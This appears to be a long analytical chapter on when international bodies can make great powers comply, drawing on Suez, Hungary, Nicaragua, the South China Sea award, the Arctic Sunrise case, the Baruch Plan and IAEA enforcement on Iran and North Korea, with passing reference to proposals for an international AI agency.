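American financial power, which now threatens the criminal court, helped the UN against Britain and France, two permanent members of the Security Council, in 1956. That November, the General Assembly called on both countries to withdraw the troops invading Egypt, and on the Soviet Union to withdraw the troops crushing a revolt in Hungary. Britain and France had left Egypt by Christmas, but the Soviet Union kept troops in Hungary until 1991. Inis Claude's view that no voting rules would let the UN coerce a great power easily fits Hungary but is harder to reconcile with Suez.

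### Suez, October to December 1956

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal on 26 July 1956. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt so that they could intervene on the pretext of separating the two armies. Israel attacked on 29 October. The next day, Britain and France vetoed an American draft resolution in the Security Council calling for Israel to withdraw, and on 31 October they began bombing Egypt.

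When a veto blocks the Security Council, members can take the dispute to the General Assembly for recommendations under Uniting for Peace, a 1950 procedure. The table gives the votes on Suez, all from UN Peacekeeping's history of the crisis except the last, which is from the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 1120* (1956).

| Date | What the Assembly voted for | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
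| 2 November | A ceasefire, withdrawal and reopening of the Canal | 64 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 November | A plan within 48 hours for a UN force | 57 | 0 | 19 |
| 5 November | A command for that force | 57 | 0 | 19 |
| 7 November | The rules under which the force would work | 64 | 0 | 12 |
| 7 November | Immediate withdrawal, again | 65 | 1 | 10 |
| 24 November | Immediate withdrawal, a third time | 63 | 5 | 10 |

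Lester Pearson, the Canadian foreign minister who proposed the UN force, abstained on the first resolution because it did not provide for anything after the ceasefire. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, told the Assembly he completely agreed and would welcome a Canadian proposal, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

Britain and France claimed to be separating the Egyptian and Israeli armies, so they lost their stated reason for fighting when both countries accepted a ceasefire on 5 November. They stopped the following night, holding only the northern end of the Canal. But they would not leave until the UN force could take over, and on 24 November all the British troops and two thirds of the French were still in Egypt.

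By then Britain was running out of dollars. The Bank of England was buying pounds to keep the exchange rate at $2.80, and it believed that traders would expect a devaluation if its reserves fell below $2 billion. Boughton (2001) explains in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century* that the invasion turned a slow loss of reserves into a speculative attack, even though Britain was earning more abroad than it spent. On 4 December the chancellor, Harold Macmillan, would have to announce that the reserves had fallen below $2 billion.

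Macmillan had expected the United States to lend Britain money or to support a large loan from the International Monetary Fund. The American treasury secretary, George Humphrey, replied that help would come when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". On 3 December, the last day a rescue could be arranged in time, the British government announced it would withdraw. Humphrey then proposed that Britain draw $561 million from the Fund at once, with another $739 million on call. The Fund's board approved the $1.3 billion package a few days later, with only Egypt abstaining.

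The United States only had to withhold its help once the run on the pound began, and it did much the same with oil. Egypt had blocked the Canal with sunken ships, saboteurs had cut the pipeline from Iraq, and Saudi Arabia had banned shipments to Britain and France. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 303d Meeting of the National Security Council* records that American officials knew on 8 November that Europe had about two weeks' supply of crude oil and would be 10 to 15% short even if every emergency measure worked. President Dwight Eisenhower decided not to consider an emergency supply plan until there was a ceasefire and the UN force was operating in Egypt.

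He also waited because he feared that the Arab states would cut off all their oil if the United States seemed to be rescuing the invaders. Humphrey was more interested in keeping leverage over Britain and France, and wanted no planned oil shipments to Europe until the two governments were complying with the UN.

The United States released the oil before the money. On 27 November the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, gave the UN definite proposals for withdrawal, according to *Aide Memoire*, a note apparently by Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld. Lloyd then delayed the public statement to consult his government and the French. A telegram listed in the U.S. State Department's *Referral of the Middle East Item to the U.N. General Assembly* shows that American officials told him in advance that they would announce the oil plan on 30 November, believing this might help him in his talks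 with the French foreign minister. Britain had nearly decided to withdraw, and the Americans were rewarding it with oil while holding back the dollars until it announced the decision publicly.

The last British and French troops left on 22 December, seven weeks after the first resolution. France had been less exposed to financial pressure because it had arranged to draw from the Fund in October, but it was fighting a joint war that Britain could no longer afford. Israel held out until 8 March 1957. It wanted to keep running the Gaza Strip and to secure passage for its ships through the Gulf of Aqaba, and it left after more American pressure and assurances about the shipping.

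Britain also faced other pressures. The opposition and much of the public were against the war, and on 5 November the Soviet prime minister hinted at rocket attacks on London and Paris. These pressures may well have hastened the ceasefire, but they explain the withdrawal less well. It came four weeks later, after the Assembly had twice repeated its demand without result, and on the day Britain had to have American money.

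### Hungary in the same weeks

Hungarians had risen against their communist government on 23 October, and the new prime minister, Imre Nagy, declared the country neutral. Soviet forces attacked Budapest on 4 November. The Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution in the Council that day, and the Assembly met in a second emergency session hours after voting for the Suez plan.

In 1956, the UN General Assembly voted 50 to 8 to call on the Soviet Union to stop its attack on Hungary and withdraw, with the Soviet Union and its allies voting against (*Resolution 1004 (ES-II) adopted by the United Nations General Assembly*, 1956). It adopted five resolutions in the week to 10 November. United Nations University's *Cases of Practice* describes their language as stronger and more specific than that of the Assembly's other resolutions on the use of force. Later that month, after reports that Soviet forces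 were deporting Hungarians, the Assembly voted 55 to 10, with 14 abstentions, to urge that the deportations stop (*Resolution 1127*, 1956).

The Soviet Union replied that a new Hungarian government had invited its troops, so the matter was outside the UN's authority. That government, which the Soviet Union had installed, refused to admit UN observers and executed Nagy in 1958. For several years the Assembly put off accepting the credentials of Hungary's delegates, a mild rebuke that still let them sit and vote. It took no similar step against the Soviet delegates.

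The General Assembly's resolutions cannot explain why the Suez and Hungarian crises ended differently, since their wording was tougher on the Soviet Union and the majorities were large in both cases. But the crises differed in several other ways at once. Britain urgently needed oil and support for the pound, which the United States could withhold, whereas the Soviet Union had its own oil and a currency that foreigners did not trade. Eisenhower could press Britain without risking war, but he was not willing to risk a nuclear war for Hungary. Britain and France had to give up a strip of land they had held for a few days, while Soviet leaders feared that a free Hungary would lose them the rest of eastern Europe. British ministers also had to answer to Parliament.

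Two cases cannot show which of these mattered most. The crises also affected each other. When the Soviet leaders decided on 31 October to invade, Nikita Khrushchev argued that the West would see a retreat as weakness and add Hungary to its gains in Egypt. Some people in the West blamed Britain and France for drawing attention away from Budapest, though it is hard to see what more attention would have achieved.

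### What the UN was worth at Suez

Those who doubt that international bodies can restrain great powers can reply that the United States did the enforcing at Suez. The Assembly never asked anyone to withhold loans or oil. The United States had opposed the invasion in the Security Council before the Assembly met, and it proposed the Assembly's first resolution. If Eisenhower had supported or merely tolerated the war, Britain would probably have received its loan, and the Assembly's votes would have had no more effect in Egypt than they did in Hungary.

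This is mostly right, but the UN made it easier for the United States to apply the pressure and for Britain to yield to it. Humphrey could demand terms that 64 governments had already voted for, instead of inventing his own for America's closest ally. Britain could say that it was obeying the UN and not the United States, and the Americans could oppose the invasion without appearing to act for Nasser or the Soviet Union.

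The UN force did more. Each government could describe the withdrawal in the way that suited it. Britain and France voted for the force's rules on 7 November, saying they had wanted an effective international force all along. In their messages of 3 December, they listed what they had supposedly secured: the UN force was arriving, and the Secretary-General would have the Canal cleared and promote talks on its future. Two months later, an American statement, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Sinai-Suez Campaign*, held up the withdrawal as an example to Israel, saying that Britain and France had "complied unconditionally".

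A way out like this can change a government's decision even if it adds nothing to the pressure. Suppose a government rates the harm of withdrawing at 35, with 20 for lost influence and 15 for humiliation, and the harm of staying at 30, for lost reserves and oil. It would stay. If a UN force cut the humiliation to 5, the harm of withdrawing would fall to 25, and the government would leave.

The real reduction in humiliation was limited. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, resigned in January 1957, and many people in Britain still remember Suez as a national disgrace. The force had a practical use as well, because somebody had to stand between the Egyptian and Israeli armies, and Egypt would not have accepted troops from the countries that had just attacked it. Hammarskjöld therefore took no soldiers from the five permanent members, and obtained Egypt's consent on 14 November, a day before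 the first UN troops flew in. The force stayed for over ten years and left when Egypt withdrew its consent in 1967, shortly before another war. (The cost of the force later set off the fight over Article 19.)

### Nicaragua drops its claim

Thirty years after Suez, the United States was the defiant member, and no country could pressure it as it had pressured Britain. After the United States vetoed the resolution on the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice still had to decide how much it owed Nicaragua. Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government estimated the reparations at $17 billion, according to the American Christian magazine Sojourners.

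The United States eventually stopped doing what the Court had condemned. It had already stopped mining Nicaragua's harbours in 1984, after the operation became public. In 1986, the year of the judgment, Congress approved $100 million for the Contras. Congress let military aid lapse early in 1988, after Americans learned that officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the profits to fund the Contras. Opponents of the aid could cite the judgment, but the scandal and peace talks in Central America explain the change much better.

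In February 1990 Nicaraguans voted the Sandinistas out. The new president, Violeta Chamorro, had American support but faced a ruined economy. Sojourners reports that from the time she took office in April, the United States pressed her to drop the case. When the Court wrote to both governments about a hearing on reparations, the United States did not answer. According to the order that ended the case (International Court of Justice, 1991), Nicaragua's representative said that special circumstances would make it extremely inconvenient to decide how to proceed in the coming months.

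Nicaragua's legislature repealed a law requiring the government to seek compensation, and on 12 September 1991 the government renounced "all further right of action based on the case". Its letter, according to *Discontinuance by Nicaragua of Case Against the United States*, cited agreements with the United States to promote Nicaragua's economic, commercial and technical development, and foreign aid began to arrive within days.

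The pressure in this case came from the United States, the state that had lost. Nicaragua depended on American goodwill far more than the United States depended on Nicaragua's, and a court ruling could not reverse that. The outcome can also be seen as a settlement, since Nicaragua got aid that it needed more than an unpaid judgment, and the threat of a large award may have given Chamorro something to trade.

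### China and the South China Sea award

On 12 July 2016 an arbitration tribunal ruled for the Philippines against China. Both countries belong to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which allows one member to take another to compulsory arbitration over many disputes. The tribunal held that China had no historic rights to most of the sea inside the "nine-dash line" on its maps. It also held that Mischief Reef, where China had built a base, lay on the Philippine continental shelf, and that China had unlawfully kept Filipinos from fishing at Scarborough Shoal. It did not decide who owned any island.

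The South China Sea arbitration award was binding, but the tribunal could not enforce it. Article 94 of the UN Charter did not help because it covers only judgments of the International Court of Justice. China's policy, which The Diplomat's *The South China Sea Arbitration Award* (2021) calls the "Four Noes", is not to accept, participate in, recognise or implement the arbitration. A Chinese society of international lawyers published a 500-page critique of the ruling.

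Researchers have nonetheless checked whether China complied. An early chart, reposted in the Institute for Maritime and Ocean Affairs' *Tracking China's Compliance with the South China Sea Arbitral Award*, gave China's actions more weight than its statements. In late 2016 the legal website Lawfare changed its rating of China's conduct at Scarborough Shoal to compliant, after China let Filipinos fish there for the first time since 2012.

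The timing suggests that China was rewarding the Philippines rather than obeying the tribunal. The new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, had just visited Beijing and set the award aside in the hope of better relations. China could therefore allow the fishing as a favour to a friendly government, and could later withdraw it. In 2023, when Duterte's successor was taking a firmer line, China's coast guard laid a floating barrier across the entrance to the shoal. Fulcrum's *Still Legally Relevant* notes that China went further in 2024 by announcing baselines around the shoal, the legal lines from which it measures its waters.

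| When | Who judged | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | Lawfare | Fishing at Scarborough Shoal now complied with the award |
| A year or so after the award | Bill Hayton, a British writer on the region | Far from full compliance, but some changed behaviour |
| 2019 | Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a Washington research project | Compliance with 2 of 11 parts, and one unclear |
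| 2021 | Institute for China-America Studies, also in Washington | Compliance "varies greatly" across the award |
| 2026 | Lowell Bautista and Aries Arugay | China "plainly did not" comply |

These verdicts differ less than they seem. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative's *Failing or Incomplete* counted each part of the ruling equally, though giving up the nine-dash line would be a far bigger concession for China than letting some boats fish. In *Beijing takes South China Sea ruling seriously*, Hayton credited China with small changes but expected it to keep the naval base and runway at Mischief Reef for the foreseeable future. Hayton also noted that China still imposed a yearly fishing ban over wide areas, in violation of the ruling. The Institute for China-America Studies, which criticised parts of the award, also saw some Chinese movement towards it.

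A more hopeful claim is that the award affected other governments. Bautista and Arugay argue in *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail* that it helped make the law of the sea the region's main framework for arguing about maritime claims. Do (2026) accepts that international opinion has not compelled China to comply, but thinks the award has made Chinese conduct "easier to criticise and harder to legitimise". Japan, Australia, the United States and the European Union now refer to the award. This amounts to publicity, the mildest form of enforcement, and it has not led China to remove any bases. The award may have deterred some new Chinese claims, but this is hard to establish because nobody can observe claims that China decided not to make.

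The United States had a reason to press China but little leverage. It sailed warships through the disputed waters and later endorsed the tribunal's main findings, but it has never joined the convention on which the tribunal relied. China depends on foreign markets, but no group of states tried to use that dependence to enforce the award. Several of the states best placed to join such an effort, including the Philippines, also depended heavily on trade with China. China withstood criticism and naval patrols, but the case does not show how it would have responded to a serious economic threat.

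### Russia and the Arctic Sunrise

Russia settled a smaller case under the same convention. In September 2013 Greenpeace activists sailed the *Arctic Sunrise* to an oil platform in the Pechora Sea to protest Arctic drilling. Russian forces seized the ship in international waters and arrested the 30 people on board. The Netherlands could bring a case because the ship flew the Dutch flag, but Russia refused to take part.

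In November 2013 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Russia to release the ship and the people in return for a bond. Russia rejected the order but freed the prisoners soon afterwards, under its own bail rules and a national amnesty. It released the ship in 2014. Russia had a reason to act quickly because it was about to host the Winter Olympics in Sochi. Using its own law allowed it to do most of what the tribunal had ordered without accepting the tribunal's authority to order it.

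An arbitration tribunal ruled in 2015 that Russia's 2013 seizure of the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship, had broken the law. In July 2017 it set compensation at €5.39 million, as Neftegaz.ru's *Russia ordered to pay 5.4 mln in 2013 Greenpeace arrest case* reported. Russia refused to pay. In April 2018 its foreign ministry was still complaining that the case overshadowed relations with the Netherlands, according to UiT The Arctic University of Norway's *Settlement of the Dispute Concerning the Arctic Sunrise* (2019).

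Dutch and Russian officials were already talking privately. On 17 May 2019 they announced a "full and final settlement" that would pay Greenpeace €2.7 million, about half the award (The Moscow Times' *Russia to Award $3M to Greenpeace in Settlement* (2019)). The foreign ministers also issued a joint statement on the law of protests at sea. In Greenpeace's *Settlement of the Arctic Sunrise case between the Netherlands and Russia*, a lawyer for the organisation welcomed Russia's agreement to a declaration "confirming the substance" of the ruling. But the statement also sets out the duties of the state whose flag a ship flies, so Russia could point to a gain as well. Raam op Rusland's *Russian-Dutch settlement on Arctic Sunrise is a recognition of international law* calls this passage somewhat convoluted and finds that it requires such states only to take reasonable care that their ships obey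 the law, as the convention already did.

It is not clear why Russia settled when it did. No great power was pressing it, and €2.7 million is a trivial sum for a government. The ministers signed in Helsinki during a meeting of the Council of Europe, where Russia was trying to regain its voting rights in the parliamentary assembly, so it may have wanted to look cooperative. It may also have wanted a legal text about protesters that it could quote later. In either case, the small size of the demand made it easy to concede.

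### When pressure is likely to work

These five disputes support four conditions that make a powerful state more likely to give way.

| Dispute | Another great power pressing | Dependence it could use | Face-saving way to comply | Size of the demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez | The United States | Dollars and oil | Handing over to a UN force | Leave a strip of Egypt | Full withdrawal in seven weeks |
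| Hungary | Only with words | Almost none | None that the Soviet Union wanted | Risk losing an ally | Troops stayed until 1991 |
| Nicaragua | None the United States would heed | None | A deal that ended the claim | Stop the attacks and pay perhaps billions | No compensation |
| South China Sea | The United States, with patrols and statements | Trade, which nobody used | Fishing as a favour to a friend | Drop vast claims and leave a base | A few changes, some reversed |
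| *Arctic Sunrise* | None | Little | A joint statement | €5.39 million | Half paid after almost two years |

A state does not need to meet all four conditions to give way. Russia paid the Netherlands although no great power was pressing it, because the sum was small and the joint statement let it avoid admitting defeat. Outside pressure seems to matter more as the demand grows, as one would expect if a government weighs what it would lose by obeying against what it would lose by holding out. The American retreat on steel tariffs in 2003 also fits this pattern, since Bush faced a rival large enough to hurt him, had to repeal only one measure, and could say the tariffs had done their job.

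Comparisons within a single dispute are better evidence than comparisons between disputes, because fewer things change. In the South China Sea, China faced a single ruling and gave way on fishing but kept its base. That supports the claim that narrow demands that are easy to meet do better, though China's wish to please Duterte also played a part. At Suez, Britain heard the same demand three times in three weeks and announced its withdrawal only when it ran short of dollars, which supports the claim about dependence.

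Suez is still hard to apply to the strongest states. Britain and France had vetoes in 1956, but they were declining powers that relied on a much richer ally. An international body can hope for the ally's help against a state like that. The Nicaragua case shows that there is little hope when the defiant state is the one others rely on.

An international body can bring about only some of these conditions itself. It can make a narrow demand and offer observers, a joint statement or a peacekeeping force, but it has to wait for a great power to decide to apply pressure. Eisenhower's reasons for pressing Britain and France in 1956 were partly personal. When his advisers met on 8 November, the acting secretary of state complained that the two countries had "kidded" the United States about their plans, and the president said with a sigh that he wished he had a complete history of the plot.

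## Nuclear control: the Baruch Plan and the International Atomic Energy Agency

Ten years before Suez, the United States proposed an international nuclear agency. It was then the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up under an agreement in which no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union refused. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites but leaves the heavier penalties to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto them. People who want an international body for AI often take this agency as their model, so it matters what it has managed to enforce and against whom.

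### Two American plans

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. A committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, asked a group of consultants to draft a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority, led the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer shaped most of its ideas. The consultants doubted that inspectors could reliably catch a government making bombs under cover of a civilian programme. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, so that any such plant in other hands would be a clear warning. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would still have plants on theirs.

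The Acheson–Lilienthal plan deliberately left out punishment. According to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's science archive, this was to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. A 1972 study for the US Congress found that Acheson and the chemist James Conant, another committee member, saw the plan mainly as a "warning device". After a warning, governments would decide for themselves what to do.

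President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the episode written with AI in mind, Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. His main addition was a set of penalties, which states would fix in advance, for offences such as making a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or obstructing its staff. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

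Baruch's argument was mostly about time. He thought a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb, but a country that seized a plant on its own territory might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Governments could easily spend that long on a debate that ended in a veto.

### Acheson's objection

Acheson thought Baruch had drawn the United States into an insoluble problem. In a conversation on 2 November 1946, recorded in a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian, he said the only violator Americans worried about was the Soviet Union. If it broke the treaty, he said, the world would split into two blocs and go to war, whatever the treaty said about voting. He called talk of enforcement "paper talk" because no "marshal or sheriff" could enforce the law against a great power. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, had made a similar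 point in public that September. He said that once a treaty was in force, the other signatories could respond to a breach as they saw fit, even by declaring war, and a Soviet veto would not stop them.

Zaidi and Dafoe agree with these critics and call the veto "strategically irrelevant". Their argument is persuasive about war, but less so about milder penalties. Only the Security Council can oblige every UN member to stop trading with a violator, so a veto over sanctions can protect a state that nobody intends to invade. Acheson himself thought the United States should still set up some system of enforcement, but not rely on it heavily.

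### The Soviet reply and the December vote

Andrei Gromyko, then the Soviet delegate, presented his own plan on 19 June. The two proposals differed on much more than the veto.

| Question | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to American bombs? | The United States disposes of them once controls work | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
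| Who runs dangerous plants? | An international authority | National governments |
| What can inspectors see? | Any site, with free access | Sites they visit periodically, as the Soviet side later conceded |
| Who punishes a violator? | The treaty's members, with no veto | Each state under its own laws, with the veto kept for UN action |

Each side proposed a plan under which the other would take the first risk. Gromyko wanted the United States to disarm before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb. Baruch wanted a survey of the world's uranium first, including Soviet deposits. Wallace complained that Baruch was asking to see the Soviet Union's only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, before deciding whether to continue the game.

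On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's veto clause by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported that Gromyko still objected to losing the veto, even over atomic penalties. Acheson had doubted that Baruch could get ten votes because he knew the British disagreed with the clause, but they voted for it anyway. The Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the veto still applied, and in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the Commission's work.

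### Whether the veto clause sank the plan

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Soviet papers described in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister doubted whether an agreement was possible or even desirable. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little reason to give it up.

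Even two governments willing to disarm would have struggled to agree on inspection. Suppose the United States would disarm only if inspectors could see at least 80% of Soviet nuclear sites, because a bomb programme might go undetected if they saw fewer. Suppose also that the Soviet Union would show at most 50%, because American bombers could use a fuller list to find their targets. No level of inspection would satisfy both governments, and removing the veto clause would not change that.

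The clause still did some harm. Baruch had told the American public that the clause was essential, which left him little room to compromise. It also let the Soviet Union present its refusal as a defense of the UN Charter. Delegates at the June meeting were already calling the clause "unrealistic" in private, according to Time's *international faces to the sun*. The Soviet Union had some reason to want a veto, because the United States and its friends could outvote it in almost every UN body.

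Dropping the clause would therefore have made the talks less bitter but would probably not have produced a treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Their list of changes that might have allowed an agreement includes Stalin's death in 1945 and an equal balance of military power, but not a better voting rule.

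### An agency that inspects and reports

The International Atomic Energy Agency is much weaker than the authority that either American plan proposed. It doesn't own the world's uranium or run the dangerous plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must let the agency check all their nuclear material. Inspectors compare a government's accounts with their own measurements and leave seals and cameras behind. The agency treats highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb, and it aims to notice within about a month if that much goes missing.

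When inspectors report a problem, the 35-member Board of Governors can find by a simple majority, with no veto, that a state has broken its agreement. The Board can cut off the agency's technical aid. It can also recommend suspending the state's membership privileges, but the suspension needs a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, where every member has a seat. The Board must turn to the Security Council for anything harsher. Russia or China can therefore lose a vote in the Board, as both have over Iran, and still veto new sanctions in the Council.

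Iran has gone through this process twice.

| Step | Who decides | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of non-compliance | The Board | September 2005 | 12 June 2025 |
| Vote to report Iran to the Council | The Board | February 2006 | 9 September 2026 |
| Demand that Iran comply | The Council, subject to veto | July 2006 | None so far |
| New sanctions | The Council, subject to veto | December 2006 | None so far |

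The first case took 15 months to go from the IAEA Board's finding to the first sanctions, and the second took almost as long just to reach the Security Council. The kind of violator Baruch had in mind could have built a bomb in either period.

### Iran from 2005 to the 2015 deal

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a plant to enrich uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. Russia and China abstained when the agency's Board found Iran in breach in 2005, but both voted in February 2006 to report it to the Security Council. Iran then stopped applying an additional agreement that had given inspectors wider access, so the agency lost information before the Council had imposed any penalty.

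The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and, when it refused, imposed four rounds of sanctions by 2010. Iran still expanded its programme from a few hundred enrichment centrifuges to about 19,000. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) credits the UN sanctions with starting the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal. But the much harsher American and European restrictions on Iran's oil sales and banks probably did more to make Iran bargain.

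Under the deal, Iran accepted extensive inspections and agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. In return, other governments lifted most of their nuclear sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. As with Iraq, a government could reasonably doubt whether obeying would spare it from punishment, this time because a great power had abandoned a deal that the Security Council had endorsed.

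### A penalty that no veto could stop

The 2015 negotiators had found a partial answer to Baruch's problem, a procedure diplomats call "snapback". If a party to the deal told the Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could then bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and the other members could not use a veto to stop their return.

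Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025. In September, a draft resolution to keep the sanctions suspended won only four of the fifteen votes, so it failed without a veto. The sanctions returned at the end of the month.

Russia and China say the three European governments had no right to use snapback, and they refuse to recognise the result. Iran agrees. In a letter of 2 December 2026, reported in Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*, its envoy told the UN that the resolution behind the deal had expired in October 2025, along with every measure under it. Monitoring the sanctions requires a committee and experts. According to Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, an American draft to extend this monitoring won 11 votes on 17 September 2026, with two abstentions, but Russia and China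 vetoed it.

Snapback is probably the closest the great powers have come to accepting Baruch's clause, though they accepted snapback only for Iran. It shows that a rule can restore sanctions over the objections of two permanent members. It also supports Acheson's view, because those two members can still refuse to apply the sanctions and can use their vetoes against the monitoring that would expose them.

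### The strikes and what inspectors lost

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States attacked three nuclear sites later that month. Iran's foreign minister has since asked whether the agency was providing political cover for the attacks, according to the Tehran Times article *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. Israel had been preparing its operation for months, so the vote is very unlikely to have caused it. Still, the timing gives governments a reason to fear the agency's findings, apart from anything the Security Council might do.

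Before the strikes, inspectors calculated that Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. At 60% enrichment, that stockpile would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. The agency now cannot say how much is left or where it is. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the material was still near Isfahan. Inspectors have never visited a newer enrichment plant there and do not know its exact location.

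Iran has let inspectors into undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power station, but not into the bombed ones. Its ambassador to the agency said the attacks had made safe access to them "materially impossible". In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. In June the Board demanded a full account of the uranium and regretted that Iran had not corrected its breach in 12 months, according to Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026).

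The Board finally voted to report Iran to the Council on 9 September, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The agency barred the 35th member from voting because it had not paid its dues, according to 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*. The American ambassador used the credibility argument, saying the resolution would show that safeguards obligations "are not optional". But Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China oppose the Board's decision.

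In November the agency reported that it could not conclude that all of Iran's declared nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use (*UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, The Times of Israel). Iran replied that inspections could not resume while the United States threatened to attack (*Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, JNS). Russia and China backed that condition in a joint statement with Iran (*Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, Al-Manar).

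The attacks destroyed much equipment and may have delayed an Iranian bomb, but they also ended the inspections through which other governments learned how close Iran was to building one. In 1946 the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would reveal targets for a preventive attack. Iran's case will make that fear harder to dismiss, even though foreign intelligence services knew about the main sites without the inspectors' help.

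### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors begin work until 1992. Their samples soon suggested that the country had made more plutonium, the other common bomb material, than it had declared. It refused them access to two waste sites, and in March 1993 it gave the three months' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked it to cooperate but imposed no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

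In June 1994 the Board cut off most of the agency's technical aid to North Korea, which left the agency three days later. This is weak evidence that penalties drive members out, because the aid was small and North Korea had already been blocking inspectors for more than a year. North Korea also stayed in the treaty, and that October it agreed to freeze its reactor in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. The United States negotiated this deal, which neither the Board nor the Council could have offered.

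The bargain collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors and in January 2003 announced that it had left the treaty. The Board again reported North Korea to the Council, which imposed no sanctions until the country had tested missiles and a nuclear bomb in 2006. The sanctions have not made North Korea give up its weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. Russia and China later acted similarly over Iran.

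A state that breaches the Non-Proliferation Treaty but remains a member can still be inspected, even if poorly. The treaty's exit clause let North Korea learn to produce bomb material as a member and then leave with that knowledge. The Security Council could have attached penalties to withdrawal in 1993 or 2003, but China, which would have borne much of the disruption if North Korea collapsed, did not want sanctions.

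### The South Korean experiments

In August 2004 South Korea told the agency that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They had produced only about 0.2 grams, but some of it was 77% enriched, close to weapons grade. South Korea also admitted separating about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982, less than a ten-thousandth of what the agency counts as enough for a bomb. It should have declared both experiments.

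That November the Board expressed serious concern but did not formally find South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the Council. Defenders of the decision could point out that the quantities were tiny, the experiments had stopped and the government was now cooperating. Iran, by contrast, had hidden a much larger programme for about 18 years.

Those differences justify a milder response to South Korea, but they do not clearly justify leaving out a finding of breach. In March 2004 the Board had found Libya in breach, praised it for giving up its weapons programme and reported it to the Council for information only. It could have done much the same with South Korea. Pierre Goldschmidt, the agency's former head of safeguards, later argued that the Board should have reported the case, because sparing friendly states made its decisions look political.

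Many Board members wanted to protect the reputation of South Korea, an American ally. Under Franck's test, the Board could have defended its leniency with a general principle, such as reporting every undeclared experiment but asking for penalties only when the amounts are large. It announced none, so Iran could call the outcome a double standard.

### The states the agency has never had to punish

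The Non-Proliferation Treaty treats China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states because they tested bombs before 1967. They are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. The treaty lets them keep their weapons for now and does not require them to accept inspection. Each has voluntarily offered the agency access to some civilian sites. The United States' offer excludes anything of direct importance to its national security.

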